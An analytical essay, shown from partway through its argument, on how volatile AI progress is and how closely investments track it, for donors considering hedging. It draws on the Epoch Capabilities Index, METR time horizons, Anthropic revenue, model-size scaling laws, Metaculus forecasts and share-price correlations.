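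A running record makes this problem worse because it can rise or stay level but never fall. GPT-4 held the record for 50 weeks. During that time Anthropic went from Claude 2, at 119.5, to Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5. Only the last 0.3 points of that improvement raised the record, because the rest was below GPT-4's score. The record also did not fall when the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about four points lower than the March version.

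These features bias the volatility estimate in opposite directions. Ignoring setbacks makes progress look steadier than it was, while recording improvements only when someone releases a record-breaking model makes it look more erratic. A record also tends to be slightly too high, because scores are uncertain and the top-scoring model is more likely than the others to have had a lucky result.

One remedy is to assume steady progress between successive records. Epoch AI did this as a check in its 2026 study of acceleration, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. It barely helps here, since drawing straight lines between the records still gives a volatility of 9.0 points in March and 4.7 in September.

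Errors in the scores also contribute to the variation in yearly gains. If the models' errors were independent, the 90% intervals would imply that measurement error alone gives the yearly gains a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points. That would explain only a small part of the March variation but perhaps a third of the September variation.

The main difficulty is that there are only three yearly gains. The textbook formula used for the averaged benchmark scores gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 57 points around the March estimate and 2 to 27 around the September one. These intervals overlap so much that the estimates do not really disagree.

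Half-yearly gains use both sets of dates. From March 2023 to September 2026 they were 0.0, 0.3, 10.1, 6.0, 7.3, 8.6 and 10.5 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If each half-year's surprise is independent of the last, the yearly standard deviation is the square root of two times that, or 6.1 points. But two very slow half-years came before five fast ones, so the true yearly figure is probably higher.

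### Why points cannot become a percentage

Volatility in ECI points can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage of a model's score, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. For example, dividing a volatility of 9 points by the best models' score of about 170 gives a meaningless 5%. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves and that only differences between models are informative.

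Applying the log growth formula to the March records gives a volatility of 6%. If Epoch had set its two anchor models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, every difference between models would be the same, but the calculation would give 24%. ECI can therefore look much less or much more volatile than Dickens's 15% estimate, depending on where its zero is set.

The S-shaped formula can convert points into growth without relying on the scale's zero point. A model's odds of success on a benchmark are its expected score divided by its expected error rate. These odds equal e^(α(C − D)), so their log growth is the gain in points multiplied by the slope α, however capable the model already was. When errors are rare, this is almost the same as log growth in inverse loss, the measure Dickens used.

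The answer then depends on the benchmark. The March volatility of 9.1 points becomes 73% a year on WeirdML and about 190% on ARC-AGI. Both figures come from the same capability scores, and neither slope is obviously a better measure of AI progress in general.

### A ratio without units

The standard deviation divided by the average gain does not depend on the index's zero point or units, because moving the zero changes neither number and stretching the scale multiplies both by the same factor. This ratio is 0.84 for the March measurements and 0.30 for the September ones. Dickens's figures give 1.4 for 1985–2019 and 0.4 for 2015–2019.

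A planner can convert the ratio into a percentage volatility by multiplying it by an assumed average growth rate. If AI progress averages 20% a year, a ratio of 0.30 implies a volatility of 6% and a ratio of 0.84 implies 17%. At an average of 40%, the volatilities are 12% and 34%. The planner needs another source for the growth rate, and the conversion assumes that each ECI point represents the same proportional improvement.

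That assumption may be wrong. Epoch describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the score. If the value of an extra dollar for alignment research depends on something that accelerates as ECI rises, its volatility relative to its average growth could be quite different from ECI's.

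The ratio can also fall even when the risk to a donor has not fallen. If the average gain doubles and the yearly surprises stay the same size, the ratio halves, but a surprise of 5 points still moves AI just as far from where the donor expected it to be. When average progress is close to zero, even small surprises make the ratio very large. The ratio is useful for comparing datasets that have no common unit, but the hedging calculation needs a volatility in the same units as the donor's estimate of how the value of money changes with AI progress.

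## Estimates from revenue, model size and forecasts

Dickens also estimated volatility from the revenue of US industries and from forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. These estimates and the benchmark figure range from 4.3% to 19.9% a year. An appendix to his essay adds estimates based on the size of AI models, and these go as high as 51%.

The measures with more data had less to do with AI. The revenue records cover four decades, but hardly any of the revenue came from AI. The forecasts of the event that worries donors cover only about two years.

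### Revenue of 66 industries

Machine learning was too young to have a useful record, so Dickens calculated the volatility of revenue growth from 1973 to 2013 for each of the 66 US industries in a standard classification of listed companies. He would have preferred to measure how much each industry produced, but he lacked good data on quantities.

| 66 volatilities combined | Revenue | Revenue relative to the whole market |
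|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by market value | 17.6% | 19.9% |
| Simple average | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Median | 14.1% | 17.2% |
| Standard deviation between industries | 14.5% | 8.8% |

He preferred the weighted average, which gives more weight to industries with a higher total share value. A simple average gives too much influence to industries with only a few small, erratic companies, and the median doesn't reflect how extreme the most volatile industries are.

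These averages are of limited use to a donor estimating AI's volatility, because volatility differs between industries, as the bottom row shows. An industry one standard deviation above the simple average would have a volatility of almost 33%. Forty years of data give a fairly good estimate of a typical industry's volatility, but AI is a single industry and may not be typical.

The second column subtracts the growth of the whole market to remove the effect of booms and recessions. This raised the volatility, probably because many industries followed the market only loosely. Subtracting the market reduces volatility only if an industry moves closely enough with it. For example, if market revenue had a volatility of 10% and an industry's revenue 17.6%, their correlation would have to be above 0.28.

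Revenue also depends on prices. An oil company's revenue can double because the price of oil doubles, even if the company pumps no more oil. An AI company that cuts its prices as its models improve may have flat revenue during rapid progress. The 17.6% figure is therefore a reasonable guess for a donor who thinks AI is about as erratic as other industries, but it is not evidence for that view.

### Revenue of AI companies

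Anthropic, a leading AI developer, published its accounts in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

Revenue therefore grew 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold, which is log growth of 224% and 247%. The standard deviation of those two figures is 16%. With only two observations, the textbook formula used for the benchmark scores gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 520%, so the estimate's closeness to Dickens's estimate for ordinary industries means very little.

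Quarterly figures give a very different estimate. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* reports growth of 132%, 144% and 47% in the first three quarters of 2026. The standard deviation of log growth across those quarters is 28%, or 56% a year if quarterly surprises are independent.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years but assumed that growth would soon slow to between fivefold and sevenfold. The third-quarter growth of 47% compounds to 4.7-fold a year, only slightly below that range, so the slowdown would have surprised the group much less than someone who had extrapolated tenfold growth.

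Growth this fast also has to slow eventually. If revenue rose tenfold every year from its 2025 level, it would reach $4.6 trillion in 2028. A slowdown from 2025's 11.9-fold growth to sixfold would lower log growth by 68 percentage points, about four times the 16% volatility estimate. Measured by the standard deviation, that would be a large shock even if everyone had expected it.

The link between revenue and capability is loose as well. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, the index's volatility of roughly 4 to 9 points would imply revenue volatility of about 65% to 140%. Anthropic's yearly revenue growth varied much less, though two years are too few to rule out luck. The group cautions that revenue also depends on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers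 and on its profit margin from serving them.

A single company's revenue also depends on its particular customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that most customers pay by usage, and that the five largest provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If those five halved their spending, revenue would fall by about an eighth without any change in what the models could do. Combining the revenue of all leading developers would reduce this problem and cancel out gains that one company makes by taking customers from another.

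Revenue and benchmark scores can differ from forecasts in opposite directions. A December 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence recorded predictions for the end of 2025 that turned out somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI revenue. A donor measuring progress by revenue would have concluded that AI was moving faster than expected, while one using benchmarks would have concluded that it was moving slower.

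AI revenue may eventually be a better basis for estimating volatility than the revenue of 66 mostly unrelated industries, but it cannot yet replace them. Even ten years of benchmark data left an interval of 11% to 29%. So far, AI revenue mainly measures how fast the AI market has grown.

### Model size and scaling laws

Dickens based the estimate in his appendix on a 2022 dataset by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. It lists published AI models with their number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and their training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). Dickens averaged each measure for each year from 2012 to 2021 and calculated how fast the averages grew.

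He then converted size into performance with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments with models of different sizes. They take the form

performance = constant × size^k

where performance is inverse loss. Taking logs turns the exponent k into a multiplier:

log growth in performance = k × log growth in size

The volatility of performance is therefore k times the volatility of size, so doubling the exponent k doubles the estimate even if the data on model size stay the same.

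| Measure of size | Exponent | Performance gain from a tenfold increase in size | Estimated volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.050 | 12% | 7.4% |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 19% | 9.4% |
| Parameters | 0.35 | 124% | 51% |

The two lower exponents come from experiments on language models by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. The highest is the top of the range, 0.07 to 0.35, that Joel Hestness and colleagues found across several fields in 2017. But they measured it against the amount of training data, so applying it to parameters requires another assumption.

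The figures do not scale exactly with the exponent, since 9.4% × 0.35/0.076 is 43% rather than 51%. Dickens probably used percentage growth instead of log growth, which gives more weight to the largest increases when the exponent is high.

The top exponent gave average growth of 34% a year, close to the 32% Dickens found in the benchmark data. But it gave a volatility of 51%, compared with about 16% from the benchmarks. So a conversion that matches the benchmarks on average growth can still give a very different volatility.

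Dickens trusted the direct measure of performance more. He attributed the extra volatility to the small sample and to differences in quality between models. Averaging the size of published models could also add noise. If nine models have 1 billion parameters and one has 100 billion, the average is 10.9 billion. If nobody publishes a giant model the next year, the average falls back to 1 billion even though AI has not got worse. The method also misses better training techniques, which can improve performance without making models larger.

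### Forecasts

The forecasts came from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Dickens used its most-answered question about when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, would appear. By April 2022, 363 people had answered it.

Dickens converted each date into a growth rate by dividing one by the number of years remaining. If AGI is 20 years away, AI has to cover 5% of the remaining distance each year, or 10% if it is ten years away. He called this conversion questionable because it assumes that AI advances linearly towards a fixed goal.

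He calculated two standard deviations. The one across forecasters is 8.9% in his table and 8.6% in his text. The one for the combined forecast over time is 4.3% in the table and 4.1% in the text. He did not explain the differences, but they are too small to matter.

The first of these figures measures disagreement between forecasters. Suppose one person expects AGI in ten years and another expects it in 50, which gives rates of 10% and 2%. If neither changes their mind, they still disagree widely, but nothing has happened that a hedge asset's price could respond to. Forecasters who agree could all bring their dates forward by ten years after a single breakthrough. Dickens calculated the second figure because a hedger needs to know how much forecasts change over time.

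The second figure has a different flaw, because the inverse of the years remaining rises as a fixed date approaches, even if nobody learns anything new. If forecasters had always expected AGI in 2032, the inverse would be 17% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 25% in 2028. The standard deviation of those three values is 4.2%, almost the same as Dickens's estimate.

Later forecasts have the same problem. The table repeats the calculation with median dates from two Metaculus questions. Dickens used the first, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The second, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has stricter criteria. The 2026 dates come from copies of the questions saved by the Longterm Wiki.

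| Question | Date of forecast | Median date for AI | Years away | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 1.97 | 51% |
| Weakly general AI | 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.79 | 56% |
| Weakly general AI | 5 April 2026 | 11 April 2028 | 2.02 | 50% |
| General AI | 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.11 | 20% |
| General AI | 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 | 14% |
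| General AI | 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | 15% |

The standard deviation of the inverse is 3.4 percentage points for the first question and 2.8 for the second. Both figures are similar to Dickens's 4.3%, but they do not reflect the large changes in forecasters' opinions. The median date for weakly general AI became 16 months later over about 15 months, so it stayed about two years away and the inverse hardly changed. If the median had stayed at December 2026, the inverse would have reached 146% by April 2026.

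For general AI, the inverse fell by about 4 points between February 2025 and March 2026. It would have risen by 5 points if the forecast date had stayed the same, so the change in opinion accounts for about −9 points. A better measure of volatility would compare each forecast with what the previous one implied for the same day, which removes the effect of time passing.

The spread of these forecasts shows how unsure people were about the date, but it is a poor guide to how much their view would change in a year. In August 2025, the middle half of the combined forecast for general AI ran from November 2027 to December 2041. Those dates correspond to rates of 43% and 6%, a gap of 37 percentage points. Over the next seven months, the rate based on the median moved by only about one point.

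Individual forecasters may change their minds much faster than the crowd. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 over about three months. This raised the inverse of the years remaining from roughly 26% to 44%, and only about two points of the increase came from time passing.

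New models had performed better than he expected, but he had also changed his assumptions. For example, he cut the length of the tasks such an AI would need to complete from three years of a skilled person's work to one year. Forecast volatility therefore reflects changes in how people interpret the evidence as well as changes in AI itself.

### Comparing the estimates

| What is measured | Period | Volatility | How close it is to AI progress |
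|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of 66 US industries | 1973–2013 | 17.6% | Distant, as most of these industries have little to do with AI |
| The same, relative to the market | 1973–2013 | 19.9% | Equally distant |
| Anthropic's revenue | 2023–2025 | 16% | Closer, but also reflects prices, customers and computing capacity |
| Model size, language-model exponents | 2012–2021 | 7.4% and 9.4% | Indirect, and misses better training techniques |
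| Model size, highest exponent | 2012–2021 | 51% | Equally indirect |
| Averaged benchmark scores | 1985–2019 | 15.4% | Fairly close, but mostly from narrow tests |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023–2026 | 4 to 9 points | Closer for general-purpose models, but has no natural percentage |
| AGI forecasts, across forecasters | April 2022 | 8.9% | Concerns the right event, but measures disagreement |
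| AGI forecasts, over time | 2020–2022 | 4.3% | Concerns the right event, but changes as the date approaches |

Dickens's main range of 4.3% to 19.9% covers the two revenue figures, the benchmark figure and the two forecast figures. He gave their average as 12.3%, or 13.7% if revenue, benchmarks and forecasts count equally. These averages seem slightly off, because the five figures in his table average 13.2%, and the three categories average 13.6%.

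Neither average is a best estimate of the volatility of AI progress. Averaging several measurements of the same quantity improves accuracy because their errors partly cancel out, but Dickens's figures measure different things, so there is no reason to expect that here.

The average also depends on which figures go into it. Dickens's footnotes give 11.3% across forecasters and 1.6% over time for the harder Metaculus question. Adding both to his five figures lowers the average from 13.2% to about 11%. Adding the 51% from model size instead raises it to 19.5%.

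The range is not a confidence interval either. Its low end comes from forecasts that change over time, and its high end comes from industries mostly unrelated to AI. Dickens put a 75% probability on the true volatility, if such a number exists, being at most 20%, which leaves a 25% chance that it lies above the range. The range is still useful for testing whether a decision to hedge would be the same at volatilities of 5%, 10% and 20%.

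## Whether movements in scores are movements in AI progress

The estimates based on benchmarks treat a change in scores as a change in AI. This could be wrong because the scale may stretch some improvements and shrink others, the scores contain errors, and the tests change.

### Scores without units

A 10-point gain on a benchmark doesn't always represent the same amount of AI progress. A typical benchmark is a collection of tasks, and the score is the share of them that a model completes. If the designers happened to include many tasks just beyond the reach of current models, the next small improvement in the models will raise the score a lot.

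A higher score usually means a better model, so a benchmark can rank models. But critics of trend-fitting argue that it can't show how far apart the models are, because any rescaling that keeps them in the same order is as valid as the original scale.

| Year | Best score | Gain in points | Log growth in accuracy | Log growth in inverse loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | | | |
| 2 | 40% | 20 | 0.693 | 0.288 |
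| 3 | 60% | 20 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 80% | 20 | 0.288 | 0.693 |

The same four results show steady progress in points, a slowdown in accuracy and an acceleration in inverse loss. Volatility is zero in points and 21% on the other two scales.

Dividing the standard deviation by the average gain, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), doesn't solve this problem, because stretching some parts of the scale more than others still changes the ratio. In the table, the ratio is zero in points and 0.45 on the other scales. The spacing of ECI scores depends on Epoch's assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and a different curve could fit the results about as well.

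The choice of benchmarks can also distort the scale. Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and many of those published from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models released that year. This may explain part of the acceleration that Epoch found in 2024, although the evidence is only suggestive.

### METR's time horizons

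A measure based on time should be less open to this objection, because time has a natural unit and a true zero. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task.

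METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve in which the model's chance of success on a task is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula behind ECI, with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the difficulty of the task. But METR gets the difficulty from human working time, while Epoch has to infer it from the models' own scores.

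In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates of how quickly the longest horizon doubles. Yearly log growth is ln(2) times 365, divided by the doubling time in days.

| Period | Doubling time | Log growth per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full series, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.3 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.9 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.9 | 17-fold |

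METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which corresponds to log growth of 1.6 to 2.4 a year. In Dickens's benchmark data, inverse loss had average log growth of only 0.1 to 0.4 a year. AI progress has probably sped up since his data ended in 2019, but much of the gap may come from the different scales.

Volatility differs just as much. The table below shows the longest horizon on 15 March of each year. The first three values come from the January estimates, and the value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from an analysis METR (2026) published in March after correcting a mistake in its method.

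| Year | Model with the longest horizon | 50% time horizon | Gain | Log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, March version | 3.5 minutes | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4, November version | 3.6 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 0.03 |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 56 minutes | 2.81 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 659 minutes | 2.48 |

The log growth has an average of 1.77 and a standard deviation of 1.52, so volatility is about 150% a year, ten times Dickens's figure. The ratio of the standard deviation to the average is 0.86, almost the same as the 0.84 for ECI's March scores. Both series follow the same few releases and use the same kind of curve, so the match is not independent confirmation.

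Having a unit also doesn't settle whether to count minutes or logarithms of minutes. The last year's gain was almost twelve times the previous year's in minutes, but slightly smaller than the previous year's in logarithms. Measured in minutes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, to its successor Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress combined.

One argument for logs is that human working time rises steeply with difficulty. An adult can answer a multiplication question in a second but might need weeks of study to answer one from a graduate mathematics exam. A model that can do tasks a thousand times longer may therefore not be a thousand times more able. An argument for minutes is that employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can take on twice as much work might be worth twice as much. A donor has to judge which scale is closer to what makes AI dangerous, because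 the measurements don't show this.

### How wide the errors are

Estimates of a single model's time horizon are very uncertain. METR estimated 214 minutes for GPT-5, with an interval from 117 to 480, and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

The intervals are wide at the frontier because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

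If these are 95% intervals and the models' errors are independent, errors alone would give the four March records a volatility of about 65% a year, even if AI had improved at a steady rate. That would account for about a fifth of the measured variance. The true share is probably smaller because the models attempt largely the same tasks. METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

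Choices of method can also change the results. The mistake that METR corrected in March had made its curves too shallow. Fixing it cut recent horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. Excluding publicly available tasks changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well.

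Better performance can even lower an estimated time horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallower. Without them, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The required success rate also affects which years seem to have fast progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at the 50% level on METR's original tasks. At the 80% level, its result was 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability. But METR finds very similar long-run trends at the two levels, so the choice of success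 rate matters more for volatility than for average growth.

The average has been fairly stable. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data up to April 2026, shows METR's doubling times as about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023, close to the January figures. Errors of a factor of two have little effect on a trend that covers a several-thousandfold increase.

### Exponential growth or a sigmoid

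Volatility also depends on the curve it is measured around. METR fits an exponential curve, which implies constant log growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a sigmoid fits the data about as well. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster until an inflection point, then slows and levels off. Using 15 leading models up to November 2025, they put the inflection at 6 June 2025, so growth measured in minutes would have been slowing since then.

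Later data show that the June 2025 inflection almost certainly did not happen. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection. In METR's revised estimates, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes in August. A sigmoid with its inflection between those two values would level off between four and seven hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and Marcus reports 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted METR's warning. Both estimates would have to be roughly two to four times too high for the sigmoid to be right.

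Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by its skill at reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid. The inflection point for basic ability came in November 2024, and the one for reasoning was due in June 2026. In this model, growth can look exponential as long as new techniques arrive in time to replace those that are levelling off. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

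METR's tasks are too short to test this forecast, but ECI provides some indirect evidence. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The ECI record rose from about 162 in June 2026 to 174 in November, which would be more than two doublings by that rule. Under the forecast, reasoning could at most double after its inflection point, and basic ability was already levelling off. The forecast therefore also looks too low, unless the rule of thumb has stopped working.

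The disagreement is partly about units. METR's trend minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the simple sigmoid minimises errors in minutes. An error of five minutes is larger than GPT-4's horizon but tiny compared with GPT-5's, so a fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two fits in minutes is unfair, and they present their curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. METR objects that the left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

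How much a change surprises a hedger depends on the curve they expected. A fall in log growth from 2.9 to 1 would be a large shock to a donor who expected exponential growth, but perhaps no shock to one who expected a sigmoid.

### Errors, changed tests and real change

Measured growth can vary because AI improved faster in some years, because the scores contain errors, or because the test changed. Researchers can partly tell these apart. An error in one year's score tends to distort that year's growth in one direction and the next year's in the other. A change in the test shifts every later score, and researchers can detect it by running old models on the new version. A real improvement should still appear when other people repeat the test.

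Changing a benchmark's tasks can change the progress it measures, even when the models stay the same. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, then retested 14 models. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Between those two models, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old tasks and 59-fold on the new ones, which is log growth of 1.6 and 2.3 a year respectively. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

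A few tasks can have a large influence on a model's time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that leading models reached in 2025. A developer that trained its models on similar tasks, even by accident, could have lengthened their horizons considerably.

The software around a model can affect its benchmark score more than the model does. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar interactive environments. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

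Inverse loss is 2.7 for the lower score and 1,000 for the higher one, a difference of 5.9 in logs. In Dickens's data, 35 years of progress totaled only 3.7. The better harness may be a real improvement for anyone who can use it, but comparing its score with an earlier model's score on the standard harness would greatly overstate the year's progress. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure.

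Faulty questions can hide progress or create the appearance of it. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix problems in real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the test. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. These flawed problems are about 16% of the whole test, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only 84%. Measured by inverse loss, progress would appear to stop at about 6.

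OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This raises scores without making models better at new work.

Real changes in pace also happen, but they are hard for outsiders to confirm. Between August and October 2026, METR examined unpublished data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

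Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so a public record can miss a real change for months. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement.

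### From test tasks to real work

Even an accurate score may not describe what AI can do outside the test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR for using unrealistic tasks and for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. The tasks are scored automatically, and none involves working with anyone else. Results also vary by field. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

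Such gaps affect volatility only if they change. If every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks, every estimated horizon is twice as long as it should be, but log growth is the same. An error that is proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones would distort measured growth as horizons lengthen, and METR has timed people on very few of its longest tasks.

Naam compared benchmark results with data from inside AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. A constant gap would not affect log growth or volatility. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.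 If that continues, benchmarks will overstate growth in useful work. Five months of data from one company is too little to show whether progress on real work is also steadier.

### Gwern's objection and Dickens's reply

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that we can learn little from benchmarks about how far away AGI is. Scores might rise every year while AI still lacks some essential ability, or hardly move in the year before a breakthrough. In that case, even a perfect estimate of benchmark volatility could be useless to a donor worried about AGI.

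Dickens replied that for a hedge to work, the asset must follow actual progress, not the benchmark. AI shares rise when companies earn more from AI or investors expect them to. If AI became able to do most office work, the shares could rise sharply even if models had scored 100% on every benchmark for a year.

That is a good defence of hedging, since bad benchmarks don't prevent the shares from paying out. But a donor can't use it to decide how many shares to buy, because Dickens's three inputs to that decision all require some measure of actual progress. Random errors in the scores do limited harm, because they raise measured volatility but lower the measured correlation. A benchmark that measures the wrong thing could make the estimate far too high or far too low, and the donor couldn't detect this from the scores.

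Share prices might also follow benchmark scores more closely than they follow AI progress. Lee thinks that METR's chart, especially the result for Opus 4.6, did a lot to make progress seem to be accelerating, although the acceleration could be a statistical artefact. If investors bought AI shares because of a result like that, a donor who held them would make money in a year when AI had not advanced unusually fast. If an important advance didn't show up in any benchmark, share prices might not respond until the advance began to earn revenue, which could be too late for the donor to use the money.

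## How closely investments follow measured AI progress

Even a donor who knew the volatility of AI progress exactly would need an investment that moves with AI progress to hedge against it. Dickens found correlations between 0.04 and 0.52 between measured AI progress and the investments he tested, but he had so few years of data on AI that the true correlation could be zero even for the investment with the highest estimate.

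### Dickens's correlations

Dickens could not test AI shares directly because all but one of the dozen or so funds that specialised in them in 2022 were less than four years old. He tried two substitutes instead.

One approach was to measure how closely an industry's share prices follow its revenue, across the 66 US industries from his volatility estimate. The weighted average correlation was 0.21, but only 0.04 after he subtracted the movement of the whole market. Most of the 0.21 therefore seems to come from booms and recessions, which move revenue and share prices together across the economy. A donor who owns a broad share fund already benefits from that part of the correlation.

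AI's correlation may differ from that of the average industry. Across industries, the correlations had a simple average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.23. With 40 years of figures for each industry, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.15, which leaves a real spread of about 0.17. A true correlation near zero or as high as 0.4 would therefore not be unusual for AI.

His other substitute was a global index of semiconductor companies. He compared the returns of this index and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with three measures of AI progress.

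| Measure of AI progress | Years | Semiconductors | S&P 500 | Semiconductors minus S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged benchmark scores | 2008–2021 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Performance predicted from training compute | 2012–2021 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Performance predicted from parameters | 2012–2021 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Dickens saw no reason to choose semiconductor shares, because the S&P 500 correlated about as well with measured AI progress. That is fair for benchmarks and parameters, but less so for compute. Semiconductor shares are more volatile than the market, so at the same correlation, each dollar of them has a higher covariance with AI progress. If their volatility is 30% and the S&P 500's is 15%, the covariance is twice as high. Donors who can borrow could get the same covariance by holding twice as much of the S&P 500.

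### How little the data can show

The usual way to find a margin of error for a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n years of data. For r = 0.17 and 14 years, z is 0.172 and its standard error is 0.302. The 95% interval for z is −0.42 to 0.76, and converting back gives a correlation between −0.40 and 0.64.

This correlation may cover fewer than 14 years, because Dickens dates it to 2008–2021 but describes the benchmark data as ending in 2019. If it covers only 12, the interval is −0.45 to 0.68. The model-size data give only nine yearly growth rates, so the interval around their correlation of 0.52 runs from −0.22 to 0.88.

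If the true correlation were 0.2 and the data showed exactly that, excluding zero would take about 97 years of yearly data. The Epoch Capabilities Index has only three yearly gains. With n = 3, the formula for the confidence interval divides by zero, so three points don't narrow down the correlation.

The correlation also depends on the years chosen. Dickens found that the S&P 500's correlation with benchmark progress turned negative if he started in 2012 instead of 2008. Relying partly on judgement, he thought a simple basket of shares would reach a correlation of 0.3 at best, and gave 85% odds that no hedge with a fair expected return could exceed 0.5. Before looking at the data, he had considered values up to 0.9 plausible.

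### Prices respond to news

Yearly correlations can also miss a real link between AI progress and share prices. A share price already reflects the profits investors expect, so it should change when they learn something new. If investors expect AI to improve by 40% this year and it does, the improvement gives them no reason to pay more.

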